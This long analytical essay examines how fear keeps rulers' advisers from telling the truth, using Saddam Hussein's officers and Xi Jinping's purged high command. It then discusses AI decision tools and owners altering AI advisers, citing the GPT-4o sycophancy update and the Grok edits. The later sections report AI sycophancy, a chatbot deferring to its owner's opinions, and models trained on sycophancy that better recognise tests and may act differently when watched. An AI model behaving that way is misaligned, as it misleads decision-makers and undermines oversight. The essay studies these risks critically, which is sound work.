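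The air force's change is the clearest example of the silencing effect in these cases, because we know both what the officers had concluded and what they told Saddam, though the account depends on one man's memory. Saddam did not kill or even dismiss Hamdani, who went on to command a corps. After so many killings, ridiculing an officer in front of his colleagues seems to have been enough to silence others.

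The Joint Center for Operational Analysis suspects that Saddam's anger was partly for show, since he also ordered studies of other countries' wars against the Americans. If so, he frightened his staff into silence on a question he wanted answered.

Saddam was also unlikely to find an honest account in his own files. After the 1991 war he commissioned many reviews of what had gone wrong, but the reviewers had to assume that invading Kuwait had been a sound decision. At one review, the commander of the Republican Guard boasted that he had spread out his troops so cleverly that American nuclear missiles were useless against them. The Americans had not brought those missiles to the war, and spreading out had made the Iraqi units easier for massed tanks to destroy.

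Fear was not the only reason for false reports. At the end of 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles were immobile and told his son Qusay to have them repaired. Mechanics received the money, and an inspector later found the vehicles freshly painted. When he asked drivers to move them across the park, none would start. Qusay ordered that nobody tell Saddam, because he had already told his father that the vehicles worked. Saddam trusted Qusay more than almost anyone, so Qusay was probably protecting his reputation rather than his life.

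Some officials may have lied for money rather than out of fear. The Military Industrialization Commission, which developed weapons, had more than 170 research projects in 2002–03. An Iraqi official said that its leaders accepted orders for weapons they knew Iraq couldn't build, then faked designs to show progress. He thought they did this out of fear, but Aziz thought they did it for money and cars. Saddam encouraged false claims by rewarding inventors on very little evidence. In late 2002 he told the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American satellites with a virus. Even if Saddam had promised not to punish bad news, people would still have been rewarded for inventing progress.

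In December 2002 some senior Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about their troops' readiness. Shortly before the meeting, his personal secretary told them to keep up a tone of high morale, saying "You must make him happy," and they lied to Saddam again. The secretary could silence them because they had to go through him to see Saddam, and he may have been afraid of being blamed for their news.

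### The plan for Baghdad

The Republican Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan for the defence of Iraq on 18 December 2002, three months before the invasion. His map showed four coloured rings around Baghdad. Guard divisions would hold positions to the north, south and east of the city, fall back together from ring to ring when Saddam gave the order, and fight to the death at the innermost ring.

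Hamdani objected that the army was throwing away its experience. Qusay replied that Saddam had already signed the plan and that the officers now had to make it work. Others pointed out that the plan ignored the rivers and bridges around Baghdad and overestimated the troops. Ali Hassan al-Majid recalled several more meetings before the war, but they settled nothing.

Saddam's security rules made the plan almost impossible to carry out. Units had to coordinate with their neighbours to retreat together, but the security services treated contact between commanders as a sign of a coup. The army was not allowed maps of Baghdad, and most of the Guard was forbidden to enter the city until the invasion was almost over.

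The idea may not have been as eccentric as Hamdani makes it sound. Another Iraqi general said that defence in concentric circles was standard doctrine at the army's staff school and had come from the British military academy at Sandhurst. In 1995, Saddam's colleagues had also discussed keeping troops close to the cities. The more serious failure seems to have been that nobody turned the outline into a workable plan, and that the officers who saw this could not get past Qusay.

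Saddam had divided Iraq into four regions in case of war, each under a relative or trusted colleague without significant experience of manoeuvring troops in battle. He had designed the regions to hold down rebellions. Once the invasion began on 20 March 2003, reports from the Euphrates valley reached Baghdad through party politicians. The defence minister, Sultan Hashim, said he was reduced to an assistant who collected information for Qusay.

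The politicians reported great successes by the Fedayeen, a militia that was losing thousands of men in attacks on the American columns. These claims were more believable in Baghdad because the Americans were bypassing most cities. On 30 March Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal, because it was "now winning". American tanks were then about a hundred miles south of the capital, refuelling for the final advance.

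### What honest advisers could have changed

Saddam expected the United States to avoid a land war, or to stop well short of Baghdad. He reasoned mostly from public events, which frightened officers had not falsified. The Americans had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 men, not many more than Iraq had lost at Fao alone. When an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the American warship *Stark* in 1987, Washington sent a diplomatic note. In 1991 American troops stopped before they threatened his rule. They later gave up in Somalia after losing what he saw as a handful of men, and from then on the United States mostly used air strikes. His forecast was reasonable in the 1990s, but it became a poor one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a worse one as an invasion force openly gathered in Kuwait.

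He also relied on France and Russia to block a war at the United Nations. His ambassador in Moscow wrote in October 2002 that Russia would not allow a resolution permitting force.

Aziz disagreed with Saddam's forecast, and in 2002 he got Saddam to cut some of the language in a draft speech claiming that the Americans would not attack. Saddam took the correction fairly calmly, but he made the same claim in public a month before the war. Qusay and some officers also urged him to mine the Gulf, destroy the oil installations and strike Kuwait first. He refused because he didn't want Iraq to be blamed for starting a war. So people could bring Saddam proposals, and he could give a sensible reason for rejecting one.

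Saddam heard warnings from Khazraji in 1990, the division commanders in 1994 and Aziz in 2002. Only Aziz got him to change anything, and that was the wording of a speech. This record probably makes Saddam look more stubborn than he was, because a witness explaining a catastrophe is more likely to remember the warnings he rejected than any he accepted. Somebody may well have persuaded him to loosen his control of the army in 1986, for example.

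Many of the commanders had also misjudged the Americans. The head of the air force and air defences told interviewers that he had expected a repeat of 1991, with some operations in the south before the Americans went home. The director of the Republican Guard's general staff had thought the invaders would stop at Basra or Amarah, in the far south. Both admissions are embarrassing, so they are easier to believe than the military intelligence chief's claim that most well-informed Iraqis secretly expected an occupation. If the two commanders were sincere, they would have given Saddam the same forecast even if they had not been afraid of him.

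Honest advisers could have told Saddam much more about his own army. If diplomacy failed and the Americans invaded, he expected Iraqi troops to inflict losses heavy enough to make them halt. That belief depended on readiness reports that his officers knew were false. Better information would probably not have saved him in battle. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis thinks that even Hamdani's idea of fighting in the cities would only have increased the invaders' losses.

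But it might have led Saddam to make more concessions before the war. In late 2002 he told his officers that he would give United Nations weapons inspectors the access they needed, so that the American president would have no excuse to attack. He was willing to make concessions even while he still believed his army could stop an invasion.

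## China: a purged high command that is buying AI decision tools

Saddam Hussein went into his last war believing readiness reports that his officers knew were false. Xi Jinping has given Chinese officers strong reasons to write such reports, and his army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has been asking companies for AI systems that analyse intelligence and help commanders plan. Xi could use these systems to learn things that frightened officers would hide, as long as the information comes from satellites, sensors or foreign sources. The systems are less likely to replace a general who can tell him that the army isn't ready, because much of the data on readiness comes from the officers themselves.

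### Who is left in the high command

Xi has removed more than 150 senior officers since he took power in 2012, according to *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The present campaign, which began in mid-2023, is China's biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026). General Zhang Shengmin's investigators started with the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, then moved on to other services and higher ranks.

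| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, loses his posts |
| 24 January 2026 | The defence ministry announces investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations |
| August 2026 | Both men lose their seats on the state commission |
| 21 September 2026 | The Politburo approves their expulsion from the party, and their cases go to military prosecutors |
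| 26–29 October 2026 | The Central Committee, the party's wider leadership, confirms 33 expulsions, including theirs, and promotes Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo |
| November 2026 | The authorities announce an investigation of Chen Jining, party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member |

Soha's *Một vị tướng Trung Quốc bất ngờ thăng tiến chưa từng thấy* (2026), a Vietnamese article that draws on New York Times reporting, counts 16 senior military officials among the 33. Only 162 of the Central Committee's 205 full members attended the October meeting, or plenum. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) confirms that Zhang Shengmin is now the only member of the seven-seat commission besides Xi.

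In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), a political scientist who studies Chinese elite politics, describes Zhang Youxia and Liu as the last two men at the top of the army with substantial operational experience. He says Zhang Shengmin has never commanded troops in the field. He also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the army's key posts have permanent holders and that interim officers hold nearly half.

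In August full generals led only two of the five theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would fight a war. Nine officers attended the October plenum wearing the badges of their commands. Based on this, UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China's plenum*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that lieutenant generals or a vice admiral probably now lead the other three. Nobody has announced the appointments, so they may be temporary.

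Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single plenum. Because Xi hadn't, Lim thought he either accepted the damage to readiness in exchange for loyalty or saw the commission as increasingly ceremonial, since he runs the army through his personal staff. The October plenum left the five seats empty, which fits both explanations. The Wall Street Journal's sources suggest a third, that few officials dare to recommend a candidate who may later be purged and Xi struggles to find people he trusts. In that case, he may want to fill the commission but be unable to.

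### The charges and the conjecture

The state news agency Xinhua published the official case against the two generals in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), its report of the September decision. The Politburo made the familiar charges of bribery, clique-building and disloyalty against both men, and added dereliction of duty. Its statement does not mention Taiwan or any advice they gave Xi about war.

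Lim reports that some analysts think the two men clashed with Xi over military modernisation. On this account, the generals argued that an army can't learn joint operations, in which its services fight together, on a political timetable. China would need such operations to invade Taiwan, but the account doesn't show that the generals told Xi to delay an invasion, because a general could want slower reforms without having any view about when to attack. Lim calls the reasons for the removals uncertain. We have Beck's memoranda and Hossbach's minutes for Hitler's generals, but no comparable Chinese documents are public, and Xi's motive remains unknown.

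Xi's loss depends on why he purged Zhang Youxia. If Zhang told him that the army wasn't ready, Xi has punished a dissenter, and any general who knows this will be slow to repeat the warning. If Zhang mainly sold promotions, he had reason to overpraise the officers he had promoted, and Xi's information might improve without him. Either way, the army has lost two men who knew how to run operations, and Zhang Shengmin's career has not prepared him to replace them.

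### Signs that officials hold back bad news

The best evidence of a silencing effect in China comes from civilian officials. In early 2024, with Chinese shares at a five-year low, the securities regulator Yi Huiman told Xi that the market was struggling because the economy was weak, and that he wasn't sure he could do much about it, according to people briefed on the meeting. Xi's government removed him shortly afterwards, and in September 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking bribes. Many governments would replace a regulator after such a fall in share prices, so Yi may not have lost his job for delivering bad news. Other officials seem to have concluded that he did. Government advisers and former officials told the Wall Street Journal that some officials now withhold bad news from Xi and others make up good news.

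A second example in the same article is weaker. After Xi met Donald Trump in Washington in September, Beijing said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces "as soon as possible". The White House had not agreed to this, and American officials guessed that Xi's subordinates had invented a success to please him. But governments often exaggerate what a summit achieved, and Xi was at this one, so it's hard to see how the claim would have deceived him.

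Lim cites better evidence about the army. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Its leaders evidently believe that some units fake their readiness. But corrupt officers would do this even without a purge, so the regulations don't show that the purge has made the faking worse.

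Analysts writing for War on the Rocks disagree about how long the damage will last. According to Lim, Rob Pierce predicts that officers who fear visible failure will script their exercises and inflate their readiness reports. Christopher Nye expects that the loss of the army's informal networks will lead Xi to base decisions on information that has little to do with reality. Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary and sees the greater danger in the late 2020s, when commanders with better credentials will have less standing to push back against Xi's optimism about war. If Wuthnow is right, the army could recover its competence but not its ability to disagree with Xi. Sudduth's analysis of purges and war implies that this would be dangerous, because a stronger army would remove one of Xi's reasons for caution.

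### The argument that AI is meant to make up for weak officers

The best-known version of this argument is *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). As Lim summarises it, they conclude that China's leaders don't fully trust the army's chain of command and may therefore look to AI decision support to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

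Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, analyse more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

Several requests are for something close to an adviser. One is for software that would list events of a certain type, with their times and places, and predict how they will develop. Another is for large AI models that would work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. At least one system would help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". The army also asked for systems that predict social unrest and political tension, recognise key leaders' voices in recordings, and write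 weekly and monthly reports on what they collect. One tactical system would control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

These documents show that the army wants such tools, but Probasco and colleagues don't know which requests led to working systems. They think many of the requests are trial purchases, because most of the budgets are small and many of the deadlines are only three to six months away. Outsiders can't easily check this interpretation, because the requests are no longer online and their report omits references to individual documents.

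The requests contain even less evidence of why the army wants these tools. Probasco and colleagues cite other research for the claim that its leaders distrust their officers' judgement. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have built decision-support systems too, and a purge isn't needed to explain why. The timing also makes it harder to connect the requests with the empty commission, because Zhang Youxia and Liu were still in office when the army published the requests, and the purge was in its first eighteen months. The interest in AI probably began with older doubts about officers who have never fought a modern war, and the purge has since given Xi another reason to pursue it.

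Distrust of officers' ability also differs from distrust of their loyalty. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a paper from an American research institute, suggests that if corruption persists at high rank, the army's leaders could seek AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. This use of AI may appeal more to a ruler in Xi's position, because a good AI adviser might supply the competence that his most loyal generals lack.

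### What PLA Daily prints about commanders and machines

Lim compares this argument with articles in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, which belongs to the Central Military Commission. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and searched their full text for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control. About 57,000 matched. He then searched for combinations of words and for phrases that appeared near each other. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No person or classifier sorted the articles individually.

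| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
| Assert the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 |

The number of articles that assert the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold, but most of this rise follows the growth in writing about AI. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled in the same period, so the share of them that defend the commander has changed little. The figures support Lim's more modest statement that enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out this message, but they don't show that the army's writers have become much more worried about being replaced.

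The articles consistently argue that AI may sort data and draft options, but only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. They frame this in terms of the battlefield and the chain of command over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because defending commanders' authority can also be a way to protect the officer corps from politicians.

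He concludes from this that the army has never publicly endorsed substitution, and that Xi would be imposing it against the army's stated position. That conclusion seems too strong. Xi chairs the commission that owns the newspaper, so he presumably doesn't mind the message. The newspaper's formula also allows a commander to formally keep the final decision while an AI system writes every option he chooses from, although the result would then reflect very little of his judgement.

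A keyword count treats praise for "human-in-the-loop" control the same as a passing mention. Lim accepts this limit and says his numbers measure how often the newspaper uses a framing, not what officers privately believe.

### How false reports become the AI's inputs

Lim's most important argument is that officers' fear can distort the output of decision-support tools. A tool that estimates whether a brigade can fight needs readiness assessments, logistics records and personnel files, all of which officers write. If they inflate these records, the tool's estimate will be inflated too, and Lim adds that it will look more certain because it comes from a machine. Systems that work mainly from sensors, such as those that recognise targets in images or track submarines, are largely unaffected. The problem is therefore worst in the tools Xi would need most if he wanted to replace the judgement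 of experienced commanders.

Suppose half of the army's brigades are ready for war. Before the purge, commanders of ready brigades reported "ready" 90 per cent of the time, and commanders of unready brigades did so 10 per cent of the time. After the purge, commanders of unready brigades do so 70 per cent of the time. The army also has satellite counts of the vehicles leaving each depot, which correctly indicate whether a brigade is ready 80 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability that a brigade reported as ready is actually ready.

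| Satellite evidence | Estimate if the tool gives reports their old weight | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 56% |
| Suggests the brigade is ready | 97% | 84% |
| Suggests the brigade is not ready | 69% | 24% |

With reports alone, the tool is badly overconfident. The satellite helps, but even when it contradicts the report, a tool with outdated settings still rates the brigade more likely ready than not. Only someone who knows how much the reports have deteriorated can make full use of the satellite. Xi is in the same position as the ruler who would have been safe if he had known what share of warnings his advisers passed on.

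The tool would probably learn how much weight to give readiness reports by comparing old ones with exercise results. If the same officers also fabricate those results, the two will agree, and the tool will learn that the reports are almost always right. Fabricated results are therefore worse than random mistakes in the reports, which would tend to disagree with the results and teach the tool to be cautious.

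Nobody outside the army knows which records its tools use, so we can't tell how far this has happened. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2025) had already described an army that hopes AI will make up for its lack of combat experience, while subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Lim adds that the AI would also draw on those filtered reports.

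### What the newspaper's silence can and cannot prove

*PLA Daily* discusses bad data often and competently. Lim found about 340 articles that link AI to data quality. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, or that narrow training data produces systems that test well but perform badly in use. The phrase for data fabrication is also appearing more often, with six uses in 2025 and 24 in the first half of 2026. Between 50 and 70 articles a year mention false or concealed reporting.

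Well over a hundred articles discuss AI and data integrity together, but none connects the fear a purge creates with corruption of the data military AI would use. Lim's searches on several other combinations of terms found articles about civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation of data or technical faults.

A keyword search could miss a writer who made the point indirectly, for example with a story about an ancient general who deceived his emperor. But the main difficulty is interpreting the silence. Editors may know about the problem and be unable to print it, since the commission's newspaper can hardly argue that the chairman's campaign teaches officers to lie. Or the army's thinkers may not have seen the connection. Lim says open sources can't settle which is true, and he bases his argument on the first possibility.

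He thinks even this would be harmful, because an army that can't name a problem in its press can't debate it there or train against it. Officers may still discuss the problem in classified studies that outsiders would never see. The 2025 regulations show that the commission can act against fabricated results without publicly explaining why officers fabricate them.

The party has in the past published the argument that rulers need honest advisers. In March 2016 the website of its discipline commission carried an essay titled "A Thousand Yes-Men Cannot Equal One Honest Advisor", according to ChinaFile's *Cracks in Xi Jinping’s Fortress?* (2016). If a party publication printed something similar about AI and readiness reports today, it would be strong evidence that someone in authority had noticed the problem.

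### A warning about machines that agree

*PLA Daily* has warned about AI advisers that tell commanders what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report by Liu, describes an article in the paper that calls AI sycophancy a "severe threat" as the army relies more on automated systems. According to the article, models may endorse a user's obvious mistakes over the facts. They can also trap him in an "information cocoon", distort assessments to justify a choice he has already made, and leave out the alternatives. The article describes the army as rapidly adopting generative AI for command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, and predicts more miscalculations and losses as a result.

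The description also fits Saddam's officers. The article blames the flattery on how developers train models and use human feedback, and experiments with commercial models have found the same tendency. The army can therefore print a detailed account of how flattery ruins a commander's decisions, as long as the account is about AI.

The warning also matters for substitution. Even if the army solved Lim's problem and gave its AI adviser perfectly accurate readiness data, a staff officer who knows that Xi expects to win could phrase his questions to fit that expectation, and a sycophantic model would then select the data that supported it. The article shows that some people in the army's press know about this risk. It isn't known whether the army's engineers test for it before they install a system.

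### Whether sensors could tell Xi what his officers won't

The best reply to Lim is that much of what the army wants to buy doesn't depend on officers' honesty. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are for systems that combine satellite images, sonar, radar and drone video, or that read foreign news, social media and business data. Such a system can find an American ship even if Chinese officers hide their failures.

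Stalin, Hitler and Saddam were wrong mainly about what foreign powers would do, and these sources cover that subject too. A system that reads the Taiwanese and American press every day could give Xi a better forecast than a general who is afraid to contradict him. However, Saddam formed his view of the United States largely from public events, and knowing about more of them would not have changed how he interpreted them. Probasco and colleagues worry that relying too much on these systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and make it harder for foreign governments to send signals that Beijing reads correctly.

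Sensors could improve Xi's knowledge of his own army too. When Qusay Hussein reported that about seventy broken vehicles had been repaired, a device that recorded how often their engines ran would have exposed him. A good model could compare the flying hours each air unit claims with the fuel it drew, and flag any mismatch. Officers who knew about these checks might also report more truthfully. Such checks are probably the most useful thing AI could do for a ruler who has frightened his subordinates, and they would not require a very advanced system.

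It would be harder to measure whether officers from different services can work together under fire, or whether a brigade commander will act when he loses contact with headquarters. Experienced generals judge this by watching exercises, and Xi has removed the two most experienced men on his commission. NBR also lists unreliable systems, a lack of trustworthy data and a shortage of talent as obstacles to AI-enabled command in China.

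Someone also has to bring the result to Xi. Shortly before the Guard commanders were due to meet Saddam, his secretary stopped them from telling him the truth, and an aide could just as easily leave a discouraging forecast out of a briefing. People who work on AI have no special protection from the purge either. Chen Jining had helped nurture the talent behind the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the former industry minister Jin Zhuanglong was among the 33 whose expulsion the plenum confirmed. Neither man is known to have fallen because of AI, but an engineer whose system contradicts the army's reports has seen people with much more powerful friends fall.

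### What evidence would decide

Procurement records could test the substitution argument more directly. If Xi is using AI to make up for the officers he has removed, requests for planning and decision support should have grown faster than requests for sensors since January 2026, and they should come from the headquarters that have lost the most people. Probasco and colleagues have data only for 2023 and 2024, but they could repeat their analysis for the later period. Contracts and user manuals would help show which tools commanders actually use.

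To test Lim's argument, we would need to compare readiness reports with evidence officers can't falsify, such as foreign governments' counts of Chinese ships at sea and aircraft in the air. If Chinese reports leaked or appeared in court cases, analysts could see whether the gap between claims and activity widened after 2023, and whether it did so most in units whose commanders had disappeared. If the gap was just as wide before the purge, that would suggest that the AI's inputs were already poor and that corruption was mainly to blame. If the gap narrowed after the purge, that would support the party's claim that the campaign has improved the army.

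Military activity alone doesn't show how the purge has affected China's military, which can send ships to sea while its commanders are afraid to report how badly an exercise went. Joseph Wu, a Taiwanese security official, wrote on 12 November 2026 that dozens of Chinese warships had held unannounced exercises off the Chinese coast in recent weeks, according to Soha. Three other Taiwanese officials thought the purge would keep the military busy with its internal problems.

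The most direct evidence would be a case in which an AI system gave Xi's staff an answer he didn't want. If they passed it on and he postponed or changed a plan, the system would have provided some of the warning he lost when he purged his generals. If they asked the supplier to correct the system, he would have lost the system's warning as well as his generals'.

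## What happens to an AI's advice when its owner changes it

If Xi's staff asked a supplier to make an AI adviser less gloomy, the supplier could probably achieve most of that by adding one sentence to its instructions. Confining the change to one subject would be harder. In 2025 the owners of two widely used chatbots altered them and had to undo the changes within days, and researchers who trained models to sound warmer found that the models also made more factual mistakes. It is less clear how much an agreeable adviser harms its user's decisions. In one large experiment, people did better on problems with a right answer after talking to a chatbot that favoured their side than with no chatbot.

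### How little it takes to get agreement

A user can sometimes get a model to agree just by arguing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models answering medical and mathematical questions switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent of cases after the user disagreed.

Instructions have a steadier effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave one chatbot instructions that imitated ChatGPT's manner, and gave another the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident about the way they were leaning. The extra sentence raised the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62 to 77 per cent, so the share against it fell from about four in ten to about two in ten. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models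 from eight companies, and none was as one-sided as the altered chatbot.

Training takes more work. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, making the tone warmer and keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten pairs. Most of the change in tone came in the first two passes through the examples. They trained GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI offers its customers, so an owner can retrain some models without having their weights.

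The times and costs in this table are rough judgements for an owner who already has access to the system.

| Change | Time | Cost | Skill | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the instructions | Minutes or hours | Almost nothing | Clear writing | Restore the old text |
| Change the sources | Minutes for one document, weeks for a whole subject | Staff time | Knowing which documents matter | Put the documents back |
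| Train the model further | Days or weeks | Computing, and people to prepare examples | Machine-learning engineering | Return to a saved copy |
| Replace the model | About a day if the new one is ready | Another licence or more computers | Running large systems | Switch back, if the old model still exists |

Even the most expensive change to an AI adviser costs far less than replacing a general who took twenty years to train. But if the owner can't predict what else will change, it may still cause the owner problems later.

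### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more agreeable when it updated GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

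OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and adjusting them to produce replies that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem, and none of them checked for sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went by the users' reactions and released the update. It also did little to announce the change, which it expected to be subtle.

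The episode shows that an owner can make an adviser more agreeable without meaning to, and that users' approval may hide the change. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it had kept the old version. It published no figures on how much worse the model's advice became, and its account of the cause is an "early assessment" of its own work. Nobody was trying to silence the model, so we can learn little from the case about owners who dislike what their advisers tell them.

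Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, doesn't have to make the model more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a remedy that keeps the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary training without letting it become more sycophantic than it was at the start. An owner who wants a frank adviser can therefore train for one, though his staff may rate its replies lower.

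In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. If suppliers offer governments the same choice, a minister could choose an agreeable adviser.

### The changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Its case is closer to that of a ruler who purges dissenters, because Musk complained in public about particular answers.

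xAI blamed its own staff for the earliest changes. In February 2025 users discovered that someone had altered Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, as PolitiFact recounts. Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed the edit to an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). On 14 May someone changed the instructions again, and Grok began to make claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject on which Musk often posts. xAI called this change unauthorised and reversed it (The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025)).

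In June, asked about political violence, Grok said that right-wing attacks accounted for most deadly incidents. Musk replied on 17 June that this was "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it" (Gizmodo, *Elon Says He's Working to Fix Grok After AI Disagrees With Him*). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that Grok's claim has been true since at least 2001. Musk also vowed to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", which would have gone well beyond editing instructions.

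By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times then asked the new version the question about violence, and it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI took it offline. The company apologised and blamed an outdated instruction that had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts on X (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*).

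Another of Grok's answers changed in line with Musk's views. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The Florida radio station WUSF (2025) reported that Grok then named low fertility rates instead, one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

The Times also tested Grok more broadly, with questions from an ideology survey. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's findings that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So xAI could move many answers in Musk's direction within weeks, but not all of them.

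A new model, Grok 4, then began looking for its owner's opinions when users asked for its own. SpaceDaily reports that it reviewed Musk's posts before answering one user's question about Israel and Palestine. In Agence France-Presse's tests, it referred to Musk on certain questions but not in most cases. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion because it was an AI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), that answers must come from independent analysis. If xAI's explanation is right, an adviser can defer to its owner even when nobody has told it to.

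These events show that an owner can object to an AI's answer and get one they prefer within weeks. They don't show that Musk ordered any particular sentence in the instructions, or that anyone made a worse decision because of Grok. An answer that suits Musk may contradict the user who asked for it. But a ruler whose office controls his AI adviser is both owner and user, so bias toward the owner and bias toward the user would both favour his views.

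Musk said he was correcting an error, and a ruler who edits his AI adviser would probably say the same. Outsiders could check Musk's claim against published studies of political violence, but they couldn't check a secret forecast of whether a neighbour will fight.

### Whether agreement spreads to other subjects

An owner who wants agreement about British neutrality presumably still wants accurate answers about ammunition. The Grok changes suggest he may not get them. PolitiFact reports that after the May 2025 edit, Grok brought up "white genocide" when nobody had asked about it. The July instructions concerned political correctness and distrust of the media, but Grok went on to praise Hitler, which xAI surely didn't want.

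Experiments on training support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their five warmer models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the question included a user's false belief. The gap was also wider when the user said he was sad. But the warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so an owner who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

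Two further checks support the view that warmth caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. They also told two models that had not been retrained to be warm, which raised errors less, and less consistently. So telling a model to change its tone may do less damage than training it to.

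Training models to agree, rather than to be warm, is a more direct test and gives a milder result. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports training several models on examples of sycophancy and then testing them for common falsehoods, compliance with harmful requests and deception, among other things. Each measure got worse by less than five percentage points. But most of the models became better at recognising that they were being tested. If a model answers differently when it recognises a test, it could be frank with a government's inspectors but agreeable with its ministers.

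Training on wrong answers is more dangerous. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, it began to behave badly in other fields too. Training on good advice in the same fields had no such effect. An owner who trains his adviser on agreeable but false answers runs a similar risk. The damage may be easy to repair. In a related case, where researchers had trained a model to write insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples removed the wider misbehaviour.

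An owner may also pass on sycophancy without noticing, because developers often train a new model on replies written by an older one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a habit of agreeing can pass from the older model to the new one even when the examples look neutral, if the developers use a common method that teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. A ministry that replaced a flattering adviser could get another flatterer if it trained the replacement on the old adviser's reports.

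None of these experiments tested whether telling a model to agree on one question changes its accuracy on others. The sentence Conlon and Schwardmann added applied to every subject and made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 of their decisions.

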